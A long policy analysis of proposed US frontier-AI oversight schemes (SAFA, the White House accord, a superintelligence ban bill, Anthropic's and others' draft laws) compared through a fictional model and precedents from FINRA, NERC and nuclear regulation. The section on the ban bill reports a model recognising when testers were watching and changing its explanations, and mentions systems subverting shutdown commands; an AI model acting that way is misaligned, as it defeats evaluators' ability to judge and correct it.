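On September 15, OpenAI said it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). The idea came from Hassabis, who had included federal supervision. Later that month, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026) reported that the companies hoped to launch the body without government oversight by the end of the year or early in 2027. They tentatively call it the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA).

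The companies had first wanted to work with the government. After the executive order for an AI regulator stalled, the White House told them to agree on standards among themselves before it got more involved, according to *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* (李, 2026), a Chinese account of The Information's reporting.

SAFA would support outside testing before release, set rules for reporting incidents, and certify auditors. It would also specify how companies should carry out the safety promises they have already made. That could be quite valuable, because a promise to "pause if necessary" means little until someone defines when a pause is necessary.

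By early December, SAFA did not appear to have launched. In September, its planners were still discussing whether it should test models itself. Some thought CAISI lacked the resources to test increasingly complex models, but they had not decided how the two bodies would divide the work. They had discussed possible leaders, including former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice, but had not approached all of them. According to Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, the companies had also not set out SAFA's enforcement powers.

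### The White House accord

Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on September 29. It is one page long. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) lists four layers of control:

- Internal controls to monitor models for cyber, biological and chemical dangers during training and deployment, and to stop them from gaining unintended access to other systems
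- An internal team to check that the controls work and fix any problems
- An independent outside auditor to assess the controls
- An independent committee of the board of directors to receive the reports and oversee the work

The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to establish standards. The accord says only that it may make sense "over time" to turn the commitments into law. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it has no formal enforcement mechanism.

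More than two months after the signing, the parties had agreed on a timetable, but most of the work was still to come. Administration officials met the companies on December 3 and set some dates, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). Each company agreed to form its internal team and hire an outside auditor by December 31, and to have minimum internal standards by January 31, 2027. The companies also "will aim" to have their board committees meet by January 31.

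A company could hire its auditor a month before it has standards for the auditor to apply, which is a little odd. Those standards would also be internal, so the audits could have the same weakness as Google's procedural audits. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who will audit the auditors. The question is fair, though her company sells AI assessments and would benefit from stricter accreditation. SAFA could eventually certify auditors, but it might not exist when companies have to hire them.

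Even a very good auditor could not stop a release under the accord. The auditor would report a serious fault to the board committee, which would decide whether to delay a product the company wanted to sell. Independent directors can force a company to fix a problem, but they owe their duties mainly to the company and its shareholders, and most of the people a pathogen might kill are not shareholders.

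### Self-regulation without a supervisor

Thomas wrote in Lawfare in April that the Frontier Model Forum lacked statutory authority, compulsory membership and government oversight. SAFA would also lack them under its founders' reported plans.

FINRA can expel a firm from the securities business because federal law requires most brokers to belong to it. If a SAFA member's new model failed a required biological-weapons test, SAFA could expel the developer, but the developer would lose only its membership and could still release the model. A company that expected to fail could avoid the embarrassment of expulsion by never joining.

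SAFA could make its rules binding by contract. Each member might deposit, say, $500 million and lose it for releasing a model that had failed a required test. A court could enforce that agreement without a new statute. But no company would have to sign it, and the founders would set their own penalties, with no agency to demand tougher ones.

The lack of an appeal would hurt companies as well as the public. If SAFA treated a developer unfairly, the developer's only recourse would be whatever internal procedure SAFA's founders had written, and then an ordinary lawsuit. This would especially worry smaller rivals, some of whom already accuse the largest laboratories of forming a cartel.

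The risk of antitrust claims also gives the founders a reason to want a statute. *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) describes this fear within the labs, and Crowell & Moring reports that plaintiffs have already sued over alleged coordination to "pace" development. Agreeing on how to report incidents is probably much safer legally than agreeing on when to release a product, but an agreement on release timing would do more to curb a dangerous race.

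### Promises among rivals

A developer that breaks a shared promise gains something now, perhaps by releasing a model two months early. It may lose later, if its rivals respond by abandoning their own precautions. Let G be the one-time gain, L the loss in each later quarter, and d the value the company places on the next quarter relative to this one. In a simple model of repeated competition, keeping the promise pays when

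G < L × d / (1 − d).

With d at 0.9, the company keeps its promise as long as the gain from breaking it is less than nine times the quarterly loss. This condition is not hard to meet in an ordinary business where the same companies expect to compete for decades. It is much harder to meet if a developer believes that a short lead in recursive self-improvement could decide the race, because the developer would then expect an enormous gain and might not worry about retaliation. Voluntary restraint is therefore least reliable in a race to recursive self-improvement, which is the situation its supporters worry about most.

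The model also depends on rivals noticing a broken promise. They would see an early release but could easily miss a skipped internal test. Placing outside evaluators in each company would help, provided they could tell the other companies what they found.

The important rivals also do not all belong to the same agreements, so a careful company can still lose customers to one that made a weaker promise or none. SAFA's planners did not expect Meta or many open-source developers to be in the first round of evaluations. According to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*, Meta signed the White House accord, but neither Meta nor Google had signed the Paris call for AI safety and security, a November pledge that OpenAI and Anthropic signed.

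Voluntary standards have a mixed record so far. The Future of Life Institute found in its *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* that five leading developers had published fuller safety frameworks, though these sometimes lacked numerical thresholds, truly independent audits or clear authority to make decisions. The improvement came as legal deadlines in the United States and Europe approached, so it may not have been entirely voluntary. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation says in *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* that developers have backslid on commitments over the past year, and it wants government to set the standards.

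Anthropic's six-week delay of its next model is better evidence for the voluntary approach. Gupta reports in *Anthropic CEO calls for AI ‘speed limits’, delays next frontier model* that the company postponed training without a legal order and that its shares rose about 9% that day. One day's share price proves little, but investors evidently did not treat the delay as a disaster. A six-month delay while Meta and xAI kept training would be a much harder test of the voluntary approach.

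Voluntary bodies look most promising for cheap measures that benefit everyone, such as a common format for incident reports. I doubt they would keep a profitable model off the market for long without a credible threat of legislation.

### A ban on superintelligence

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar think AI companies should stop building more powerful systems until the government can control them. On September 3, they announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. According to their summary, the bill would permanently ban developing or deploying superintelligent AI. It would also pause "advanced AI development" until a new cabinet-level agency was running and had set rules for safe development and a process for reviewing models.

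The agency would monitor frontier systems throughout their life cycle, supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, and oversee the destruction of any superintelligence. People who violated the ban or the pause could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies would face a "corporate death penalty". Sanders and Casar compare the prison terms to those for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons.

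They argue that the companies admit they do not fully understand their systems, and that those systems have already escaped control. Sanders's office adds that OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic had each promised to stop or pause under certain conditions, but that none had taken meaningful steps to back up that promise. Anthropic announced its delay after that statement was written, but a few weeks is far less than the bill would demand. On the day Amodei published his principles, Casar renewed his call for a ban.

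Some safety researchers, including Westover and Sheffield, think that testing models one at a time cannot make development safe. Results from OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra give this view some support. Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem* reports that misaligned outcomes on one internal test fell to 3.4% for Astra, from 18.8% for an earlier model. But Astra also began to recognize when testers were watching and changed its explanations, so the lower score could reflect better behavior, better recognition of tests, or some of both. Testing still has some use, because Astra struggled to hide its reasoning on complex tasks.

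In remarks quoted by Common Dreams, Amodei rejects a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable". He thinks that developers can build AI safely, that its benefits are great, and that authoritarian states must not build it first. Andrew Yoon of CivAI, a safety nonprofit, replies that nothing in Amodei's proposals would stop progress from accelerating dramatically. They disagree largely about whether safety research can catch up while development continues, which testing today's models cannot settle.

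### Defining and verifying a ban

The bill's summary counts a system as superintelligence if it matches or exceeds human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or could easily be modified to do so. A system also counts if it can devise and carry out a plan to disempower humanity, including by overthrowing the US government.

The first definition may already include products on sale. Current models match most people at many kinds of writing, programming and mathematics, and the summary does not specify whether the comparison is with an average person or an expert, or how many domains count. These details matter because an engineer could face 20 years in prison. The sponsors' press release uses a narrower phrase, systems that "surpass human intelligence", but it also lists the ability to subvert shutdown commands among the grounds for a ban. In the summary, that ability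 is one that developers would remove under the agency's supervision. The two documents therefore leave unclear whether a developer would have to repair such a system or destroy it.

The second definition, based on dangerous capabilities, is closer to the danger but much harder to apply, because nobody can safely test whether a system could overthrow a government by letting it try. This is awkward for people who support a ban because they think tests are unreliable. If testers cannot tell whether a model is dangerous, they cannot tell whether this definition makes it illegal.

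Congress could avoid part of this problem by banning training runs above a fixed amount of computation. Inspectors could check chip purchases, electricity use and computing logs before anyone knew what the finished model could do. The limit would sometimes stop harmless models, and it would have to fall as developers learned to get more from the same computation. It would also do little to stop developers from improving existing models without a large training run. Still, it is probably the easiest of the available definitions to enforce.

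A different weakness of the pause is that it ends only when the new agency is ready. Underfunding the agency could therefore keep development paused indefinitely, whereas underfunding CAISI under OpenAI's plan would delay only the tests. Supporters may welcome this because companies would want the agency to succeed, but a president who disliked a particular developer could exploit it. The bill would need a deadline for the agency's rules and a way to challenge delay in court.

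The permanent ban has no such exit. A March 2026 draft bill from Bernie Sanders's Senate office, which would have halted construction of new AI data centers, quoted a less absolute statement by the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and others. They wanted a prohibition to last until there was "broad scientific consensus" on safety and strong public support. That condition would be hard to measure, but it would allow the policy to change with the evidence.

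An American ban would also need to reach other countries. A September report from Mozilla, cited by Tom's Hardware, put leading open-weight models just over four months behind leading closed American ones. Many of the open-weight developers are Chinese. If they kept up their pace, the United States could lose its lead during a year-long pause. But they might slow down without new American models to learn from, so four months is only a rough guide.

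Sanders wants a treaty with China that would pause advanced AI development. Steve Bannon, Trump's former adviser, also wants to slow work on superintelligence, but he opposes negotiating with China and would cut off its AI industry. Export controls could make large training runs abroad more expensive, but they would not let inspectors see what a foreign data center was computing. A treaty could allow such inspections if both governments agreed to admit foreign experts to some of their most sensitive facilities. Copied model weights would be even harder to find because they fit on ordinary storage devices.

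## One model taken through each plan

In this fictional case, a company with $2 billion a year in AI revenue has trained a model with 3 × 10^26 FLOP. It gives the model to whoever has to review it on day 1 and wants to release it on day 31. On day 25, the testers report that the model gives serious help with cyberattacks. The company's safeguards block most such requests, but a patient user can get around them by splitting an attack into harmless-looking steps. The company could have a better safeguard ready by day 61. In a slower version of the case, the testers do not finish until day 75.

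The model exceeds both numerical thresholds that the companies proposed in June. Google's is 10^26 FLOP. Anthropic's is 10^25 FLOP and applies only to developers that have more than $500 million in annual AI revenue or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. This example assumes that Anthropic's draft bill keeps that threshold. The other plans would let Congress, a standards body or the Commerce Department set the threshold, so the example assumes that they cover the model too.

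### Two plans that leave the decision to the company

Under OpenAI's plan, the testers work for CAISI. OpenAI leaves the deadline to Congress, so this example assumes 30 days. CAISI reports on day 25 and recommends the better safeguard. The company can wait for that safeguard, or release the model on day 31 with the old safeguard and publish the finding along with its reasons for not waiting. A few independent researchers could learn of the weakness before the release, because OpenAI's blueprint lets a company share a model with them while CAISI is testing it.

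If CAISI is slow, the company may release the model on day 31 with no finding to publish. Any report CAISI still writes comes after the model has been on sale for 44 days.

Google's plan would begin with audits of procedure, and during that phase no outsider would have to test the model before release. The finding on day 25 would come from the company's own staff or from government testers it had given early access. The FARO would receive only the company's signed statement that it had followed its framework. The company could honestly sign on day 31 if its framework commits it only to reducing the danger, but it would have to hold the model back until day 61 if the framework forbids release while users can still get serious help with an attack.

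The public could read the framework but probably not the finding. An auditor might examine the decision as much as a year later, and would report to the FARO in confidence. The release does not wait for the audit. Google also hopes other governments will automatically accept models the FARO has verified. If a signed statement counted as verification, a company with a lenient framework could use it to sell the model in several countries.

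### Three plans that let someone else stop the release

In the mandatory phase of Hassabis's plan, the model would have to pass the Standards Body's tests before the company could deploy it in the United States. Hassabis wants evaluations of a model's capabilities, and this model could fail a test of raw skill at cyberattacks, no matter how good its safeguards were. If the testers instead attacked the product that customers would get, the better safeguard might let the model pass after day 61. Hassabis does not say which kind of test a model would have to pass.

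Hassabis sets no deadline for the compulsory review, so a slow one would presumably keep the model off the market until at least day 75. He suggests updating the tests about every quarter, so they could change during a review that long, and the rules would have to specify which version applied. The public would notice that the model had not been released but might not learn why.

Under the American AI Security Act, the NSA would review the model. If the NSA recommended the better safeguard on day 25, the company would generally have to install it before releasing the model, so the release would move to day 61. The wording of the recommendation matters a great deal, because the company can finish installing a particular filter but might never finish removing the model's ability to help attackers, since the same skill lets the model find faults in a customer's own software.

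If the NSA were slow, it could extend its review to day 60, after which the company could release the model anyway. The company might release it with the old safeguard, since nobody would have told the company about the weakness. Press accounts of the bill mention no duty to publish the NSA's findings.

Under Anthropic's draft bill, evaluators examine each company periodically, so an assessment may not coincide with a release. Suppose one does, and the evaluator finishes on day 25. If the evaluator decides it has found an "imminent enumerated risk", it must tell the Commerce Department within 72 hours, by day 28. Commerce could then ask a federal judge to suspend the model.

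The judge would have to believe that an attack was imminent and would exceed the bill's thresholds of $1 billion in damage or 50 deaths or serious injuries. That would be hard to show when there is no known attacker and the safeguards usually work. Many evaluators would not report an imminent risk, and the model would go on sale on day 31. The company would have to publish a transparency report on it, according to Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI*. It would also have to share its test findings, as a company spokesperson says in The Business Times' *Anthropic pitches AI safety bill to lawmakers*. The public might therefore read about a danger that the government had no power to stop.

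A later version of the bill could change this result. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reports that safety advocates thought the draft would make a dangerous model harder to stop, and that Anthropic promised to revise it. Anthony Cimino, who leads the company's federal affairs team, said the aim was to let a court block a model with "dangerous capabilities and insufficient safeguards", based on an independent evaluator's assessment. That description fits the fictional model almost exactly and does not mention imminence. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, quotes the statement and replies that Cimino addresses marginal complaints and misses the bill's central problem.

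| | Who learns of the danger before release | Who decides | What the public sees | If testers report on day 25 | If testers need until day 75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's plan | CAISI and the company | The company | The finding and the company's response | Release on day 31 or 61, as the company chooses | Release on day 31 without a finding |
| Google's FARO, first phase | The company, and the government if it has early access | The company, within its own framework | The framework, but not the audit | Release on day 31 or 61, depending on the framework | No outside test to wait for |
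| Hassabis's mandatory phase | The Standards Body and, presumably, the company | The Standards Body | Not specified | No US release until the model passes | Presumably no US release until the tests are finished and passed |
| Anthropic's draft bill, as reported | The evaluator and the company; Commerce by day 28 if the risk is "imminent" | A judge, at Commerce's request; otherwise the company | A transparency report and test findings | Probably release on day 31 | Release on day 31; any report to Commerce due by day 78 |
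| American AI Security Act, as reported | The NSA and the company | The NSA, through its recommendations | No publication reported | Release on day 61 with the better safeguard | Release on day 61, perhaps with the old safeguard |

### When a release is worth stopping

The strictest plan is not necessarily the best, because delay also has a cost. Let p be the probability of the harm that stopping the release would avert, H the size of that harm, and D the cost of delay. A regulator that wants the smallest expected loss should stop the release when

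p × H > D.

Suppose D is $50 million, a plausible figure here. The company takes in about $164 million every 30 days, so if the new model would raise its sales by 30%, a 30-day delay would cost it about $49 million in revenue. The cost to society could be lower, because some of those sales would go to rivals or come later, or higher, because customers also lose by waiting.

For a harm of $1 billion, p × H is $1 million at a probability of 0.1% and $10 million at 1%. Both are less than D, so the release should go ahead. For a harm of $100 billion, p × H is $100 million at 0.1% and $1 billion at 1%. Both are more than D, which justifies stopping the release. The break-even probability is D / H, which is 5% for the $1 billion harm and 0.05% for the $100 billion harm.

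Safeguards lower p, the probability of an attack. If they cut the chance of a $100 billion attack from 1% to 0.1%, the expected damage falls from $1 billion to $100 million, but the release should still wait.

The chance that somebody attacks with the model will usually be higher than p. If attackers could do the same damage with a rival's model, stopping this one prevents very little of it. A 30-day delay also prevents little if the company does nothing with the time, because the same attack could come a month later. The delay helps most when the company uses it to finish a better safeguard.

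The company would calculate differently because it can't lose more than it owns. Suppose it is worth $20 billion. With a 0.1% chance of a $100 billion attack, it expects to lose $20 million by releasing the model and $50 million by waiting. It would therefore release the model, although the public would be better off if it waited. For the other three combinations of p and H, the company and the public reach the same answer, provided that courts would make the company pay for as much of the damage as it could. If victims could trace the damage to the model only one time in ten, the company would also release it when the chance of the $100 billion attack was 1%. A veto therefore adds most to liability law when a harm would be enormous and is either unlikely or hard to trace.

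### How an imminence test departs from the rule

The test in Anthropic's draft bill is whether a harm above a fixed size is imminent. A judge would probably find that none of the four combinations meets it, since few people would call a 1% chance imminent. The government would then have to allow both of the releases that the rule would stop. If the judge required the harm to be more likely than not, the probability needed would be ten times the break-even probability for a $1 billion harm and a thousand times for a $100 billion harm.

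The fixed size causes a separate error. A 50% chance of $900 million in damage is an expected loss of $450 million, nine times D. But if nobody would be hurt, the draft would not let the government act on this risk, even if the attack were imminent.

Courts may still prefer the imminence test, because witnesses and documents can show whether somebody is preparing an attack. Under the expected-loss rule, a judge deciding whether to suspend a model must estimate p in advance. For a $100 billion harm, the judge would stop the release at 0.1% and allow it at 0.01%, and no existing test of a model can reliably tell these probabilities apart. Courts do have some experience with a similar rule. In a well-known 1947 negligence case, Judge Learned Hand weighed the burden of a precaution against the probability and size of an injury, but the accident had already happened.

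Companies have reason to fear an official who can choose p and H freely. A 1-in-100,000 chance of $10 trillion in damage comes to $100 million, which is twice D, and no company could disprove so small a probability. A narrow test also gives customers more confidence that a product they rely on will not disappear because an official became nervous.

Requiring harm to be imminent also makes sense when the harm is far enough off that officials can learn more and still stop the model in time. They can do so if the model runs on the company's own servers and somebody notices the misuse early. But once an attacker has used the model to plant malicious code in a power company's network, suspending the model would not remove the code.

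Congress could reduce the error by requiring a lower probability for larger harms. A statute might allow a release to be blocked if a $1 billion harm is more likely than not, or if a $100 billion harm has at least a 1% chance of occurring. Both probability thresholds are well above break-even, so the test would still favor the company. It would block one of the two releases that the imminence test wrongly allows, but would still allow the one with a 0.1% chance of harm.

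### Where the plans part

According to Axios, the company leaders disagree about whether the government should be the sole final referee. The fictional case raises several more specific disputes, which the formula cannot settle because they are mostly about whom to trust with the estimates.

One question is whether reviewers can be honest when the industry pays them. Google's and Hassabis's proposals and Anthropic's draft would all let companies fund at least some of the reviewing.

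OpenAI and the sponsors of the American AI Security Act rely instead on the government being competent enough to reach a useful finding within a month or two. Any plan that lets officials set conditions for a release also risks political abuse, because they could demand more of a company the president dislikes.

When a model is checked matters as much as who checks it. Under the draft bill, the evaluator's report could come weeks after release. Even a review that begins on day 1 would be too late to prevent anything that went wrong while the company was using the model internally. A plan may also not cover the model at all. An equally dangerous model trained with 8 × 10^25 FLOP would be above Anthropic's threshold but below Google's initial one, so its developer would not have to join the FARO.

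## Do industry-funded regulators police their own members?

Industry-funded regulators punish their members, and sometimes put them out of business. Their record is weaker when the member is large, or when a new rule would cost every member money. Google wants an AI regulator modeled on two of these bodies, FINRA for securities brokers and NERC for the power grid. Both have records going back decades, but the courts are still deciding how much power Congress can give a private regulator.

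### How FINRA regulates brokers

Most brokers have had to join FINRA or its predecessor since 1983, according to *FINRA Under Fire*, a survey of the court cases by the law firm Quinn Emanuel. FINRA oversees more than 3,200 firms and 630,000 registered people. The firms fund it through fees based mainly on their revenue, staff and trading. The Washington Examiner's *The fifth branch of government needs to go*, an opinion piece in favor of abolishing such bodies, puts FINRA's budget at $1.7 billion and its staff at 4,200, compared with $2.1 billion and about 4,100 for the SEC, which supervises it.

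Public governors narrowly outnumber industry governors on FINRA's board. Its examiners inspect the riskiest firms about once a year and the others at least every four years. Most firms accused of a violation settle. A firm that contests the charge goes before a FINRA hearing panel and can then appeal within FINRA, to the SEC, and finally to a federal court. FINRA can fine a firm, suspend it or expel it.

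Besides approving and changing FINRA's rules, the SEC can investigate brokers itself, enforce the rules in FINRA's place, remove FINRA's governors for cause and withdraw its recognition of FINRA. The Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, listed these other powers in *National Horsemen's Benevolent and Protective Association v. Black* (2026), a case about horseracing.

In May 2019, FINRA asked for comments on a rule for high-risk brokers, which would label a firm "restricted" if it had far more past misconduct than similar firms. A restricted firm might have to set money aside so that customers who won claims against it could collect. FINRA submitted the rule to the SEC in November 2020, the SEC approved it in July 2021, and it took effect in January 2022. The process took 32 months, 18 of them before FINRA sent the rule to the SEC, so an industry body can be slow even when its supervisor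 is not the main cause of delay.

*A FINRA for AI?* (Kahn 2026) reports that FINRA restricted no firms in the rule's first year, though SLCG Economic Consulting found at least 13 that seemed to qualify, using public records of complaints, regulatory events and ties to expelled firms. SLCG advises law firms that handle securities disputes, so it may have an interest in finding bad brokers. The rule also lets a firm cut staff to avoid being restricted. Even so, it is hard to explain why FINRA restricted none of more than 3,200 firms.

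### Fines, large firms and missed frauds

FINRA imposed just under $90 million in fines in 2023, and it expels only a handful of firms in a typical recent year. In June 2021 it imposed its largest penalty until then, when the trading app Robinhood paid a $57 million fine and about $13 million to customers. The fine was about 6% of Robinhood's 2020 revenue.

Brad Bennett, who once ran FINRA's enforcement department, thinks the fines are too low. Kahn quotes him as saying that some larger brokerages find it cheaper to pay a multimillion-dollar fine periodically than to pay for compliance. Suppose proper supervision would cost a broker $10 million a year, and neglecting it leads to a $20 million fine every four years. The fines average $5 million a year, so the broker saves money by breaking the rule.

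Whistleblowers have also accused FINRA of doing little about problem brokers at major firms such as JPMorgan Chase, and Senator Elizabeth Warren says FINRA favors the brokerages that fund it. These accusations do not prove capture, but they matter for AI because every member of an AI regulator would be a large or at least very well-funded company. FINRA's expulsions, its most impressive sanction, fall almost entirely on small firms.

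A regulator can also fail without favoring anyone. FINRA's worst failures were not catching the frauds of Bernard Madoff and Allen Stanford, which collapsed in 2008 and 2009. Stanford's brokerage sold about $7 billion in certificates of deposit from his own bank in Antigua. A special committee of FINRA's board reported in September 2009 that at least five sources had given FINRA credible warnings about the certificates between 2003 and 2005. FINRA did not open a full investigation, partly because its staff doubted whether the certificates were securities, and therefore whether it had authority over them. Madoff stole through an advisory business that FINRA did not regulate, but FINRA's examiners regularly inspected his brokerage, and the committee found that they had come across facts they should have pursued.

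The SEC had wider powers than FINRA but also failed to catch Madoff. Its inspector general found that the agency had received six substantive complaints about him since 1992 but had never verified his trades. Replacing FINRA with a government agency would probably not have stopped him.

The Stanford case is the more useful warning for people drafting an AI law. If the law covers only released models, the regulator's staff could set aside an employee's report about a dangerous model that a developer uses only internally, for much the same reason that FINRA's staff set aside the warnings about Stanford.

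### NERC and the cold-weather standards

The blackout of August 14, 2003 showed that NERC's voluntary rules were not enough. An Ohio utility's power lines sagged into overgrown trees while a software fault had disabled its alarms, and the failure spread until about 50 million people in the United States and Canada lost power. A joint U.S.-Canadian task force found that the utility had violated several NERC policies, and in April 2004 it recommended making the standards compulsory. Congress did so in August 2005, and the first standards became binding in June 2007, nearly four years after the blackout.

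NERC's board consists of independent trustees, but the industry votes on each draft standard before the board does. A draft normally needs two-thirds of the industry vote, which is weighted by type of company. FERC, the supervising agency, can then approve the standard or send it back, but it cannot write one itself. NERC and its regional partners audit companies and can fine them. In 2019 NERC fined one utility $10 million for 127 violations of its security standards, or about $79,000 each. NERC withheld the utility's name, but reporters identified it as Duke Energy.

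Electricity suppliers fund NERC, whose budget FERC approves, and pass the cost on to customers. Thomas would spread the cost of an AI regulator similarly, through a charge on computing.

No blackout on the scale of the 2003 one happened in the next two decades. But NERC was very slow to require power plants to prepare for cold weather.

- February 2011: Cold shut down power plants in Texas and the Southwest. Staff of FERC and NERC recommended better preparation, and NERC issued a voluntary guideline.
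- January 2018: Plants failed in the cold again. In July 2019 the staff recommended compulsory standards.
- February 2021: More than 4.5 million people in Texas lost power during a winter storm, and at least 210 people died.
- August 2021: FERC approved the first compulsory standards, which mostly required cold-weather plans. They took effect in April 2023.
- February 2023: FERC approved a standard requiring plants to be able to operate in extreme cold. It also ordered NERC to clarify the exceptions and shorten the time companies had to comply.
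- June 2024: FERC approved a revised version and ordered more changes.
- September 2025: FERC approved a third version.

It took more than 12 years after the 2011 failures to get any binding rule. Preparing for the cold was costly for many power companies, so few of them had a reason to push for a strict rule. Thomas's hope that rivals will police each other is weakest when a rule would be costly for many of them at once.

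FERC shares the blame, since it could have ordered a standard in 2011. But once it did act, it made things worse that FERC couldn't write the rule itself. It had to send the cold-weather standard back twice, whereas an agency with the SEC's powers could have corrected the exceptions in 2023. This is good evidence for Thomas's proposal to let the supervising agency write a rule when the SRO's response is inadequate.

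### The nuclear industry's private inspector

American nuclear operators set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in December 1979, nine months after the accident at Three Mile Island. Every company that runs a nuclear power plant in the United States belongs to it. About every two years, a team that includes staff from other companies' plants visits each plant and grades it. INPO keeps the grades confidential but shares them with the industry's chief executives. A poor grade can raise a plant's insurance premium.

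INPO's standards do not have the force of law, so it is not an SRO in the sense that FINRA and NERC are. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, a government agency, writes the binding rules and can close a plant. The political scientist Joseph Rees argues in *Hostages of Each Other*, his 1994 history of INPO, that the industry body depends on that threat. INPO had criticized the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years without much effect. In March 1987 the commission shut the plant after learning that operators had been sleeping in the control room. INPO wrote to the owner's board in January 1988, and the company's top executives soon left.

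Peer inspection works well in nuclear power because a meltdown at one plant could turn the public against all operators. Most operators in the early years were also local monopolies, so their engineers could help another company run its plant better without helping it take their customers. Frontier developers share the risk from one another's accidents to some extent, since a catastrophe would bring strict regulation for all of them, but they compete directly for customers and may gain a great deal from being a few months ahead.

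INPO has also missed safety problems. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio discovered that acid had eaten through about six inches of steel in the reactor's lid, which neither INPO nor the government's inspectors had caught. A second layer of inspection helps, but both layers can miss the same problem if they rely on what the operator tells them.

The nuclear example supports SAFA, the standards body OpenAI, Google and Anthropic are planning, only if a government agency can step in when peer pressure fails. Graham Steele reaches a similar conclusion from financial history in a September essay for the Roosevelt Institute, a think tank.

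### The constitutional case against FINRA

Under the private nondelegation doctrine, Congress may not give government power to a private body unless a government agency remains in control. Courts usually say the private body must be "subordinate" to the agency. FINRA's opponents use this doctrine to argue that FINRA, if it is private, has too much power without supervision. They also argue that if FINRA is really part of the government, its hearing officers are federal officers who were not properly appointed.

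Alpine Securities, a brokerage that FINRA tried to expel in a fast-track proceeding, made both arguments. On November 22, 2024, the federal appeals court in Washington gave it a narrow victory, stopping FINRA from expelling it until the SEC had a chance to review the order. FINRA's expulsion orders took effect before the SEC could review them, and the court found that this probably violated the doctrine. According to the Yale Journal on Regulation, the court treated expulsion differently from other penalties because an expelled firm has to close its securities business, and a later victory at the SEC cannot undo that.

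The Supreme Court declined to hear the case on June 2, 2025, which left FINRA's structure in place but open to future challenges, according to Venable's *Supreme Court Denies Certiorari to Decide FINRA Authority* (2025). FINRA moved the same day to require SEC review before any expulsion takes effect, according to Quinn Emanuel.

Alpine's wider challenge has since failed in the trial court. On April 23, 2026, Judge Beryl Howell ruled for FINRA on seven of the eight claims (AltsWire, *Court Dismisses Alpine’s Constitutional Challenge to FINRA Authority*). She held that FINRA is a private entity, so the rules on appointing federal officers do not apply to it. The eighth claim was that firms facing FINRA penalties are entitled to a jury. Howell decided that she had no jurisdiction over it and that Alpine would have to take it directly to an appeals court (Bloomberg Law, *Finra Gets Brokers’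 Challenge to Enforcement Power Tossed*, 2026).

The jury claim may be more serious. In *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024), the Supreme Court held that the SEC needs a jury trial when it seeks civil penalties for fraud. In March 2026, the Sixth Circuit, another federal appeals court, rejected a challenge by Eric Smith, whom FINRA had barred for life and ordered to repay more than $130,000. He lost because he had not raised the jury argument before the SEC, but the majority suggested that he might otherwise have been entitled to a jury. Judge Murphy, writing separately, asked whether Congress can make people give up that right as a condition of working as a broker, now that membership is compulsory. An AI regulator with compulsory membership would raise the same question.

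Two brokerages and their chief executive filed another case in Delaware on April 1 over harm they say they suffered before a hearing. They say that within days of FINRA's public accusation, a firm that processed their trades dropped one of them and another firm closed personal accounts. Similarly, if an SRO announced that it was investigating an AI developer's model, hospitals and banks might stop using it long before anyone decided whether it was dangerous.

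### The horseracing cases

The Horseracing Integrity and Safety Authority, a private body that Congress empowered in 2020, writes and enforces safety and anti-doping rules for thoroughbred racing. Like FINRA, it works under a government agency, in this case the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). Judges have disagreed most clearly about private regulators in cases involving the Authority.

The dispute began with the authority's rules, which the FTC could originally check only for consistency with the statute. When people objected to a rule on horseshoes, the FTC told them it had no power to question the authority's policy. In November 2022 the Fifth Circuit held this arrangement unconstitutional. Congress then let the FTC "abrogate, add to, and modify" the rules, using language from the law on FINRA. All three appeals courts to consider the amended provision have upheld it, according to FBT Gibbons'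 *Off to the Races* (2026).

The Fifth and Sixth Circuits disagree about enforcement by the horseracing authority. On December 17, 2025, the Sixth Circuit upheld the authority's powers because the FTC has the final say over the rules and their enforcement (Bloomberg Law's *Sixth Circuit Again Finds Horseracing Safety Law Constitutional* (2025)). It reasoned that the FTC could use its power over the rules to control investigations and penalties too. On June 11, 2026, the Fifth Circuit held that Congress had given the authority the power to investigate, search, fine and sue, and that an agency cannot use a rule to change how a statute divides power.

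The Fifth Circuit did not think it was enough that the FTC could review a penalty afterward. By then, private investigators may already have searched someone's property, and the penalty usually applies while the person appeals. In one case, investigators found two buckets of a newly banned substance that a veterinarian had forgotten in his trailer. The authority fined him $5,000 and banned him for 14 months. By June 2026, its website listed 3,307 enforcement rulings, so this private regulator has been willing to punish people.

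The Fifth Circuit contrasted the FTC's limited role with the SEC's much stronger powers over FINRA, but expressly took no position on whether FINRA is constitutional. It also put its ruling on hold. As of July, the horseracing law still applied in most of the court's territory. On May 15, Oklahoma and other states asked the Supreme Court to review the Sixth Circuit's decision, according to the Court's docket for *Oklahoma v. United States* (2026).

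### How Congress could make an AI regulator survive in court

The safest course is to write the statute to satisfy the Fifth Circuit, which takes the strictest view. The supervising agency would need authority to change any rule, as the FTC now can in horseracing. It would also need authority to stop or take over an investigation, approve subpoenas and searches, and bring its own cases. The statute itself should grant these powers, because the Fifth Circuit would not let an agency create them later by rule.

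FINRA is therefore a safer legal model than NERC. FERC has more power over NERC than the FTC originally had over horseracing's regulator, but it cannot edit NERC's standards, and Thomas notes that some courts have indicated a supervisor must have that power.

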